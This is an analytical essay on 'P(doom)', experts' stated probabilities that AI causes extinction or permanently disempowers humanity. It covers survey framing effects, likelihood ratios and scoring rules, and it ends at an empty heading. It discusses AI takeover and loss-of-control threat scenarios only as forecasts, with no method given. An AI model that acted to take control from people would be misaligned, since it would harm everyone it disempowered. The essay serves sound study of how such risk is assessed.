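# Expert probability estimates of AI catastrophe as evidence and as signals

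## What experts say and the two ways of reading it

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal name for a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its own future. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) writes that experts worry most about people turning very powerful AI into a weapon or losing control of it. Some people count only human extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

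The term began as shorthand among the rationalists, a community centred on the web forum LessWrong whose members routinely put probabilities on their beliefs. The programmer Tim Tyler used it there as early as 2009, and AI researchers later adopted it. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn publicly about AI. A year later, an Australian rock band named its record label after it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream" that October. In December, Shapira asked two Hollywood producers for their P(doom) in *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, an episode of his interview show Doom Debates, where the question is a regular segment.

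Much of the recent attention to these estimates dates from one week in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, resigned and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger supported him on X and gave a numerical estimate. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that this was his personal view and not the company's, and he later added that the risk from today's models is low. Within days, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, endorsed a similar figure on the BBC, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Nate Soares, president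 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave his estimate in words, which Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quoted. In November, Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, published an open letter to his family on Thanksgiving. Faisal (2026) reported its contents in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*.

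| Speaker | Date | Stated probability | Event | Time span | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | cited September 2026 | 99.99% | p(doom), undefined | none | Scribner |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | September 2026 | "the most likely outcome" | everyone on Earth dies | none | Scripps News |
| Nikola Jurkovic, METR | 26 November 2026 | "similar to that of a coin toss" | AI destroys or disempowers humanity, if nobody deliberately slows its development | before the end of 2030 | Faisal |
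| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | 10–20% | p(doom), undefined | none | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | a decade | International Business Times |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | "within the next decade" | Financial Express |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | cited September 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom), undefined | none | Scribner |

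LeCun's best-known estimate, under 0.01%, dates from 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", an outcome too vague for anyone to tell afterwards whether it had happened. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, gave an estimate of 50% in October 2026, if someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

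Several of these people put little weight on the precision of their own estimates. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess", and a month later told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

People also tend to lose the event and the time span when they repeat someone else's number. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but the summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, has "by 2030". Perhaps Coxon's "by the end of the decade" got mixed up with Hubinger's wording. The change matters because a 10% risk over about four years implies a yearly risk more than twice as high as 10% over ten years. Percentages for different events also get put side by side. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*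 set Hinton's 10% beside another 10%, from a survey of more than 270 experts. Those experts were judging the chance that, without further safeguards, AI causes over a million deaths (about one eight-thousandth of the world's population) or over $100 billion in losses within five years.

### Four things a listener might learn

A listener who has Hubinger's full statement, including the event and the time span, might learn something about whether AI is going to kill everyone. They might learn his credence, the degree of belief he actually holds, which could differ from the number he states. They might learn about his underlying model, the causal beliefs about AI capabilities, alignment and institutions that a credence could come from. Or they might learn which group he belongs to.

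His post touches on all of these, though not equally. He described his model mostly outside the number, adding that researchers have no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one. He spoke for the group first, writing "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and then switched to "I personally" for the percentage.

"Informative" needs a definition that works for every one of these targets, and the likelihood ratio supplies one. Take any hypothesis, and ask how probable the statement would be if the hypothesis were true and how probable if it were false. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio:

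LR = P(statement | hypothesis true) ÷ P(statement | hypothesis false)

A ratio of 1 means that the statement carries no information about the hypothesis. To update, the listener multiplies their prior odds by the ratio. Here is an example with invented figures, in which a researcher answers "above 10%":

- *The speaker belongs to the AI safety community.* 60% of members would give that answer and 20% of other researchers would: LR = 60 ÷ 20 = 3.
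- *Catastrophe is coming.* 50% of researchers would give that answer in a world headed for catastrophe and 40% in a world that is not: LR = 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25.

A listener who thought there was a one-in-five chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the speaker belonged to the community now puts it at about 43% (odds of 3 to 4). If the same listener put the risk of catastrophe at 10% (odds of 1 to 9), the answer raises that estimate to about 12%. A number can therefore be evidence about the risk while also revealing the speaker's company, so showing that it is a signal does not show that it is worthless as evidence.

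A statement can reveal a speaker's group without the speaker intending it. It is an identity signal only if the speaker makes or shapes it to show which group they belong to. The likelihood ratio also depends on what the listener already knows. Anyone who knows that Hubinger runs alignment research at Anthropic learns almost nothing about his group from "more than 10%". They should ask whether someone in that job would have given a lower number if the evidence inside the company had looked better. If everyone in the job would say "more than 10%" whatever they saw, the likelihood ratio for the world is 1, meaning the statement is no evidence about the actual risk.

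### The charge that the number is a badge

The best-known complaint about p(doom) comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, so he is clearly not trying to play down the danger. Many people assume he invented the term. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his thread on the subject, partly because its writer had assumed so too. Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent two decades telling people at parties to stop trading made-up dates for when advanced AI would arrive, and just as they seemed to listen, they began trading p(doom) instead. He gave five objections.

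He argued that a useful probability has to be conditional on action. Two people who agree about how dangerous the technology is may give very different totals if one expects governments to step in and the other expects nobody to. As a partial fix, the post proposes asking separately about doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques, and about doom all things considered.

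Yudkowsky also argues that people with the same number may have wildly different models. A commenter on the post offered an analogy in which two people meet at a party and each reports the average of a list of numbers. Both say "seven" and conclude that they agree, though their lists may have nothing in common. Before the exchange, they at least knew that they were ignorant of each other's list.

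Two of the objections concern turning a feeling into a percentage. Yudkowsky describes his own sense of the risk as rough log-odds, and thinks that forcing an intuition into a number may harm one's thinking. Log-odds are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). On this scale the step from 90% to 99% is about six times as long as the step from 50% to 60%, so a small change in a strong feeling can produce a large change in the odds. He adds that most people lack even basic training in calibration, the skill of giving probabilities that match how often things happen, yet they have to give a number to answer the question.

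His last objection, the one people quote, is that the number's actual social role is that of "some sort of weird astrological sign". He thinks this does not help anyone think without pressure about the factual questions that should come first. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have also linked the number to identity.

The objections make a fairly complete case when sorted by the four targets. The missing condition and the variety of models mean that a listener learns little about the speaker's underlying model. The rough feeling and the lack of training mean that the stated probability is a poor guide to the speaker's credence, if the speaker has a definite credence at all. The remaining target is the group, but only the astrological comparison concerns signalling, and Yudkowsky bases it on long acquaintance with the people concerned and gives no data. The comparison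 also overreaches, because a person's star sign has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for everything they believe about AI, and it is hard to accept that the same is true of an answer of 99.99% as against one of 0.01%.

Outsiders make a harsher version of the charge. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, calls the Bay Area's forecasters of doom a "millenarian death cult" and thinks that charts, numbers and simulations give them an illusory objectivity. His precedents are the population forecasts of around 1970, above all Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food within the decade. These precedents deserve more weight than the cult label, because a forecaster can belong to a fervent group and still be right. Earlier groups of this kind made confident, quantified forecasts that failed, which is a reason to think that such groups would predict doom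 whether or not it was coming. That is in turn a reason to bring the likelihood ratio for the world down towards 1.

Yudkowsky proposes asking people instead for the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that they think would prevent extinction. The answer would show more of how a person thinks about the risk. Participants in the discussion objected that the question leaves unclear whose policy is meant, overlooks sets of measures that work only together, and treats prevention as all or nothing when any real policy leaves some probability of extinction. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer a number at all. He had little confidence in his own answer and thought that routinely asking people for quick figures makes those figures look more important than they are.

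### The defence: one bit, and the trouble with words

Liron Shapira has a stake in the p(doom) question because he built a show around it, and the title of his *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* gives his own answer. He concedes that if nearly everyone put the risk between 10% and 90%, p(doom) would be a dumb meme and arguing over 30% or 70% would waste a debate. But more than a third of his guests do not accept that range. Asking for the number may therefore yield only about one bit of useful information, and he thinks he should get it first because it tells him where to begin with a guest.

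A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a third of guests fall outside the range and two-thirds inside, learning which side a guest is on gives 0.92 of a bit, so his estimate is arithmetically sound. The split seems to be at least as even among researchers, so it probably isn't just a result of a debate show picking guests who disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher put extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%, the lower edge of Shapira's range.

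His best example is a debate between Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. Their positions made much more sense to him once Tegmark had put the risk above 90% and Ball had put it below 0.1%, and he concluded that they disagreed about policy because they disagreed about risk. The numbers did match their policy positions, but the example doesn't show whether their views on risk shaped their views on policy or the reverse. Someone who dislikes regulation may settle on a low number for that reason, and someone who has campaigned for a halt may settle on a high one. Each may also have taken both his policy and his number from the people around him. In all these cases the listener gets the bit of information, but it may be about the speaker's model of the risk or about his group.

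Shapira's concession keeps a coarse sorting of estimates into low, middle and high but gives up the exact numbers, which is a bigger loss than he seems to think. On his view, the gap between Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Jurkovic's roughly even odds should hardly matter. Most of that gap may indeed come from differences in the event, the time span and the condition attached to each estimate.

A different reply is that people would otherwise say something less informative. One of the term's defenders on LessWrong argued that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no less vague than "50%", and it gives the hearer less to go on. Another described safety researchers who chat cheerfully about their work and, when asked how large the risk is, say "high". Climate scientists say "high" too, and only asking for a number reveals that some of the AI researchers expect AI to kill them and their children.

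The table has examples of this. Soares's "most likely outcome" could mean 51% or 99%, and LeCun's comparison with nuclear war is of little use to readers who don't know how probable he thinks nuclear war is. Critics of p(doom) answer that a vague word at least sounds vague, while a percentage sounds exact, so two people can mean different things by it without noticing. They are right, and this is a reason to attach an event, a time span and perhaps a range to the number. But it only weakly supports going back to adjectives, which have all the same ambiguities and no common unit.

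People interpret even a clear number differently depending on whom they compare the speaker with. Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, gave about 15% and called herself an optimist. That description is fair to people used to hearing 50% or 90%, but most others heard a senior official put the chance of catastrophe at roughly one in seven. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is no higher on its face, yet it made headlines as an alarm. Someone who thinks that worried people say 50% and everyone else says 10% will take Khan's estimate as a sign that she is not among the worried, while someone who expects ordinary officials to say zero will conclude that she is.

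## How the question shapes the number

Three researchers who gave estimates in the autumn of 2026 were answering different questions, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out, so their numbers don't rank them by how alarmed they are. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving said about 50% but gave no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% for the next three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone could agree with both Hubinger and Williams by thinking there is an 85% chance that governments or companies will slow AI down, and that this would remove nearly all of the danger. The remaining 15%, multiplied by Williams's 70%, comes to 10.5%.

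### What the question leaves open

"Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of society, or a takeover by AI systems. A takeover might leave people alive, and everyone could die without one, for instance if somebody used AI to design a virus. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction from the collapse of civilisation, since a catastrophe could kill billions and still leave survivors. People live scattered across the planet and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so an AI that wrecked the world's institutions would need another way to kill everyone left. A person's estimate for extinction alone should therefore be lower than their estimate for extinction or collapse, perhaps much lower. One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread, reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, called this kind of ambiguity their biggest problem with the term.

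Differences in time span are hard to correct for. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10% over ten years would become 65% over a century. But if the speaker thinks most of the danger comes when someone first builds a superintelligence, and expects that within the decade, their figure for the century could be barely higher than 10%. A listener can't convert the ten-year figure into the century figure without knowing when the speaker expects the danger to come, which is part of the underlying model the listener hoped to learn about.

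Some people estimate the risk if someone builds superintelligence, while others multiply that risk by the chance that anyone does. An estimate can also depend on the speaker's expectations about policy, which Yudkowsky wanted to separate out. Those expectations can mislead a listener who wants to know what governments should do. A reader of Hanania argued that nobody should treat low forecasts as a reason not to regulate AI, since the forecasters may have given low numbers because they expected regulation.

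Safety researchers also have to decide whether their estimates should account for their own future work. A forecast should include the work they and their colleagues will do, but a warning might describe what happens if they do nothing more. If the warning succeeds in preventing a catastrophe, it will look wrong afterwards. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. The first was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research. In the second, the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Someone who thinks the technical problem is hard but expects researchers to solve it could honestly give a low answer to both.

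Bensinger's event is also very broad, because it includes futures in which everybody survives. A commenter on his *Existential risk from AI survey results* compared the results with estimates from attendees of an earlier conference, who had estimated only the probability of extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI. The commenter thought the narrower event was unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups. This was only a guess, but it is a reason not to attribute every such difference to wording.

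### One set of beliefs, three answers

Suppose a researcher believes the following (the figures are invented):

- There is a 40% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, and an 80% chance that someone does so this century.
- Whenever it comes, there is a 50% chance that governments will by then supervise its development strictly.
- If someone builds it under present policy, there is a 50% chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity. Under strict supervision the chance is 10%.
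- If AI takes control, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies soon afterwards.

She estimates the chance of losing control if someone builds superintelligence by averaging over the two kinds of policy: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

A journalist asks her how likely AI is to kill everyone within ten years. She multiplies 40% by 30% by 50% and says 6%. A survey asks about extinction or permanent loss of control this century, so she multiplies 80% by 30% and answers 24%. At a party someone asks what happens if a company builds superintelligence the way things are going now, and she says 50%.

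Her highest number is more than eight times her lowest, though she hasn't changed her mind or shaded her answers for the audience. That gap is wider than the one between Hubinger's 10% and Jurkovic's even odds. Anyone who heard only the numbers would probably think they came from three people, one fairly relaxed and one very frightened. She could add a fourth number, because her 50% assumes that safety researchers keep working. If she thinks the figure would be 70% if they all stopped tomorrow, then 70% is an honest answer to a question about how much their work matters.

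### What changed when AI Impacts changed the wording

Invented beliefs can only show that such gaps are possible. The best evidence on how real experts respond to wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace led its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to her account in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2,778 participants in the 2023 survey had all published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

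| What causes the outcome | 2022: mean, median (answers) | 2023: mean, median (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 15.7%, 5% (149) | 16.2%, 5% (1,321) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 20.5%, 10% (162) | 19.4%, 10% (661) |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | 14.4%, 5% (655) |

The middle row describes a narrower event than the top row, because AI advances could cause human extinction in ways other than people failing to control an advanced AI, such as through deliberate misuse. The narrower event can't be more probable, but it got the higher numbers in both years. Anyone who gave 5% to the first question and 10% to the second would be contradicting themselves.

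AI Impacts gave the versions to different random groups, so no respondent saw more than one and nobody contradicted themselves. The result is a framing effect, in which two groups with roughly the same beliefs gave different answers because they read different words. Chance is an unlikely explanation because, given how widely individual answers varied, the 2023 gap of 3.2 percentage points is about 2.7 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. Some respondents would probably have given a higher number if they had received the narrower question. Its mention of loss of control may have brought a particular story to mind, and people tend to find an event more likely once they can picture how it would happen. Many might have noticed the inconsistency and corrected it if they had seen both versions side by side.

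Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question made little difference. The mean was 1.8 points lower, a gap that chance could easily produce. Perhaps most researchers think that if AI destroys humanity, it will do so this century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the time span. The averages fit both explanations. If the second is right, adding a date does little to make the question less ambiguous.

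Answers to a fourth question give more reason to suspect that individuals contradict themselves. It asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would one day exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among its possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, well below all three means in the table, though the median was still 5%. Each participant answered this question as well as one of the other three, so the same people gave both sets of answers. Assuming that the technology exists should, if anything, raise the risk. The format may explain the drop, because people who also have to assign probability to good outcomes have less left for extremely bad ones. Some respondents may also have expected less capable AI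 to cause the catastrophe, which this question leaves out. Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is fair for the medians but less so for the means.

Dates shift with the wording even more than risks do. In the same survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. The format of the question also mattered. Those who gave a probability for each of several fixed years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. These effects matter for p(doom) because any estimate with a deadline depends on when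 the speaker expects powerful AI to arrive.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to the survey on broader grounds. He declined to take part after reading the questions, and told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He argues that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI threatens it. Comparing three versions of an extinction question can't test this, because all of them raise the subject. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes, respondents were asked an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. As Portfolio says, this doesn't refute the AI Impacts figures. A person can think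 there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more from day to day about something else. But the 3% result does suggest that many researchers work out a probability when surveyed, rather than already having one in mind.

### The fourth survey and the median that doubled

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, so the answers predate that month's public alarm. The analysis covers 1,580 researchers, and about a tenth of those invited replied. According to Portfolio, the mean answer to the general question about future AI advances was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across all three versions of the question, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%. Of these researchers, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports the same mean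 and median in round numbers.

The median answer to the general question doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median probably jumped because people answer in round numbers. Few respondents seem to write 7% or 8%, so the median stays at 5% until half of them answer 10% or more. In 2023 the share answering at least 10% was already between 41% and 51%, depending on the version of the question, so a small shift in opinion was enough to move the median to 10%. The questions hardly changed from round to round, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms for that year, so the rise in the mean may well reflect a real but modest increase in concern.

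News reports can blur the wording further. Gizmodo, citing the 2023 survey, reported a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. But 5% was the median answer to the general question, while the question about losing control had a median of 10%. Both questions also covered disempowerment, which people could survive.

### Percentages, odds and fifty-fifty

A percentage scale is awkward for rare events. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is extremely unlikely will often write 1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind, even if they would call one in a million about right when comparing it with other remote dangers. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds for other low-probability events gave estimates nearly a million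 times lower than the others did, which is like moving from 5% to one in twenty million.

The examples may have lowered people's estimates, just as the percentage scale had kept them high, so the tiny number isn't necessarily the real one. These graduates probably had no stable number at all. Experts' estimates may be more stable. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, and Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that further examples of rare events wouldn't lower their estimates radically.

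Asking people to choose among ranges can also affect the result. When Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026, the organisers asked the audience the general AI Impacts question, but offered seven ranges as answers and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' median of 5% in 2023. Most of the difference surely comes from who chooses to attend a talk about human extinction. But as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, the added assumption may have pushed the answers up, and the ranges may also have affected them. The lowest range was "Under 5%", so a person who would have written exactly 5% had to choose 5–20%, which the analysis then counted as 12.5%.

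The Harvard survey labelled its 40–60% box "roughly a coin flip", but people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I have no idea". The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many survey respondents who answer 50% mean it this way, not as an estimate of probability. If they are right, a group's average will drift towards 50% as its members become less sure what to think, and the average will look like alarm. The survey partly addressed this by also asking respondents how confident they were. Their average confidence before the talk was 2.7 on a scale from 1 (a pure guess) to 5, so a fair number of those who chose the 40–60% box may have meant that they didn't know.

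Irving and Jurkovic both compared the risk to a coin toss as well. Presumably they meant it, but a simple way to check such an answer is to ask the same person about half the time span. Someone with a real estimate of 50% by the end of 2030 should give a lower figure for the end of 2028, while someone who means "I don't know" will say fifty-fifty again. Another way is to let people decline to give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that some thought the risk low, and one group said that nobody knew enough to estimate it. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put it between 60% and 80%. They were all asked about the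 same event and deadline and still disagreed, so the disagreement is much more likely to be about AI itself.

In 2010 the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed using a person's other answers to judge how precise a stated probability is. If someone uses only multiples of ten throughout a questionnaire, their "10%" should count as a range from 5% to 15%. If they use only 0, 50 and 100, their "50%" could mean anything from 25% to 75%. People also tend to round more finely near the ends of the scale, where precision matters most. Rounding 52% to 50% changes almost nothing, but rounding 0.1% up to 1% multiplies the stated risk by ten. Yampolskiy's 99.99% amounts to odds of 9,999 to 1, about a hundred times the odds at 99%, and it is hard to think of evidence about AI that would let anyone tell those two apart.

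Most speakers' numbers, then, probably distinguish about 1% from about 10%, and about 10% from about 50%, but not 10% from 12%. This is somewhat finer than Shapira's three groups, which would put 10% and 90% together. Some purposes require less precision. One of Hanania's readers thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to try to make the risk hundreds of times smaller.

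### Better questions

Conditional questions deal most directly with the ambiguities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts judged many of the risks under specific scenarios of AI progress. Comparing the scenarios gives a rough idea of how much of the risk comes from rapid progress, which can't be seen from a single total. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread thinks the most useful estimates are conditional on both how misaligned the AI systems are and what people are doing to reduce the risk. Someone choosing what to work on needs these estimates because they show where effort would make the most difference.

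Another participant objected to the usual condition, superintelligence "under present conditions using present techniques", because the techniques will have changed by the time anyone can build a superintelligence. The answer may therefore greatly overestimate the risk. This participant also expected people to quote it as a prediction of what will actually happen. That seems very likely, given how quickly Hubinger's "within the next decade" turned into "by 2030". People also tend to add more conditions. In 2023 Bensinger made a much more detailed chart for people to describe their views, but according to the LessWrong post that reproduces the thread, it is too complex for anything but an occasional survey. Two conditional numbers, one for present policy and one all things considered, may be about as many as people can keep track of in a conversation.

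Ranges are an easier fix. The same post recommends saying "somewhere between X and Y%" to anyone who can't defend a more exact figure. A range can also show changes that a single number misses. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and had each give both an estimate and a 90% range. When the models did more reasoning before answering, their estimates barely changed but their ranges widened, mostly at the upper end. These results are weak evidence about the actual risk, since the models learned from what people had already written about it.

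A range around a probability has no obvious meaning. A range for a person's height covers where the true height probably lies, but AI will either cause a catastrophe or not, and nobody will ever measure the "true" 10%. The range is best read as how far the speaker thinks their estimate might move if they learned more or thought for longer. Even then, "between 1% and 50%" leaves out which end the speaker leans towards, which anyone making a decision needs to know. Neel Nanda, who once declined to give an interviewer a number, gave only a lower limit in a series of video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research released in 2026. According to SMARTmania, he put the chance of human extinction at no less than 10%, which he called an absurdly high number. A lower limit may suit him because it lets him say the risk is high without claiming precision that he doesn't think he has.

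Yudkowsky asks what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, rather than asking for a probability. Some complained that this question is vague and all-or-nothing. One critic said that a person's preferred policy follows from their model of AI just as their p(doom) does, so asking for the policy reveals no more about the model. A defender answered the all-or-nothing complaint by comparing the question to asking how to fix a door. Replying that a new hinge has a certain probability of working is unhelpful, the defender said, because the point is to get people to say what is broken. Another participant objected that fixing a door is far easier than predicting the future, and imagined someone in 1920 asking for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France within fifty years. No policy could have guaranteed that, the participant argued, and it would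 have been better to ask which policies best supported peace. The same participant disliked the word "minimum" because they saw no virtue in doing the least that would save everyone.

One participant answered Yudkowsky's question, and the answer is better evidence than the argument around it. This person thinks nobody can reliably align a superintelligence. In their view, if human-level AI needs models far larger than today's, the minimum policy would be a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by China and the United States under a military treaty. If someone could build it from existing models for less than $50 million, perhaps no policy would be enough. A p(doom) of 80% or 90% would have revealed none of this. The answer shows that the cost of building human-level AI is a crux for this person, a question whose answer would substantially change their view, so someone who disagrees could start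 there.

That makes it a good question for a long conversation but a poor one for a survey, because policies, unlike probabilities, have no median. It is also harder to answer, a drawback acknowledged in the LessWrong post, whereas most people who follow the subject already have a rough sense of the risk. Another commenter proposed a shorter question: "Don't tell me what it is. What would change your p(doom)?" This asks directly for the crux and works whether the person's number is high or low. Someone who has thought the matter through should be able to name something, while someone who picked up the number from friends will find it harder unless they also picked up the friends' reasons.

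## Rewarding honest forecasts when the outcome cannot be scored

Even a well-worded question gives nobody a reason to answer it carefully or honestly. Statisticians solved this problem for ordinary forecasts by paying people according to what happens. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) traces the idea to Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. The payment formulas are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting their credence. If people who state a p(doom) faced such a rule, a listener could treat the stated probability as their credence. But they don't, and nobody can impose one for extinction in the usual way.

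### How a proper score works

Call the forecaster's credence p and the stated probability q. The Brier penalty is the squared distance between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Some writers double it.) The logarithmic penalty, or log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. A forecaster wants either penalty to be as low as possible. Before the outcome is known, they expect a Brier penalty of

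p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't do anything about the first term on the right. The second is zero when q equals p and grows as the two move apart, so honesty is the best policy. The expected log penalty is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Its slope as q changes is (q − p) ÷ [q(1 − q)]. The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the lowest point is again at q = p.

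Suppose someone with a credence of 5% reports 20%. Their expected Brier penalty rises from 0.0475 to 0.07 and their expected log penalty from 0.199 to 0.292, both increases of about 47%. If an organiser fined them $1,000 times the Brier penalty, they would expect the exaggeration to cost them $22.50 on average. It would reduce their fine only if the event happened, which they consider 5% likely.

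If the same person understates the risk and says 0.1%, their expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.0024, about a tenth of the increase from exaggerating. Their expected log penalty rises by 0.148, which is more than the increase from exaggerating. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the log score for this kind of question because it is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. Someone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets an infinite log penalty, whereas a Brier penalty is always small enough to recover from.

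These results assume that forecasters care only about their average payoff. Offerman and Palley show in *Lossed in translation* that people who dislike losses more than they like gains may shift their reports towards 50% under a Brier-type score, and so overstate the probability of a rare event. Most real forecasting also takes place in contests that rank people instead of paying them their scores. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that when only the top scorer wins, even the best forecaster can have a reason to report something other than their true beliefs.

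An honest forecast can also be uninformed. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) describes a person who has to estimate how often a coin lands heads, never flips it, and says one half. This is what they believe, and a proper scoring rule gives them no incentive to report anything else. An honest p(doom) could likewise reveal the speaker's credence without telling a listener anything about AI.

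### Why the payment fails for extinction

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares forecasting global catastrophes to an employee telling a manager how likely the firm is to go bankrupt. The employee can collect a reward only if the firm survives, so their best answer is zero whatever they believe. Similarly, a forecast of extinction can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen. The Brier penalty is then q², where q is the reported probability of extinction, so forecasters with credences of 60% and 0.01% would both do best by reporting zero.

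Lehmann also points out that a proper score still works if there is only a small chance that anyone will check the answer. An organiser could ask for forecasts about ten scientific studies and pay for the forecast on whichever one somebody later repeats. But the chance of a check must be the same whether or not the forecast comes true, and nobody could check a forecast of extinction if it came true.

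The wait weakens the incentive further. A $22.50 fine due in 2100 is worth about 60 cents today to someone who discounts the future at 5% a year. If humanity survives until then, that single result will be only weak evidence of whether 10% or 0.1% was the better forecast, since both gave survival at least a 90% chance.

Some scholars want a rule that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, because they consider underestimating an existential risk the worse mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reject this because it would damage forecasters' credibility. They would rather collect unbiased forecasts and let policymakers decide afterwards how cautious to be. Their approach seems right, at least for anyone who wants to know what forecasters believe, because rewarding exaggeration would make high estimates less informative, just as payment after the event makes low estimates uninformative.

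### Three ways to support a number

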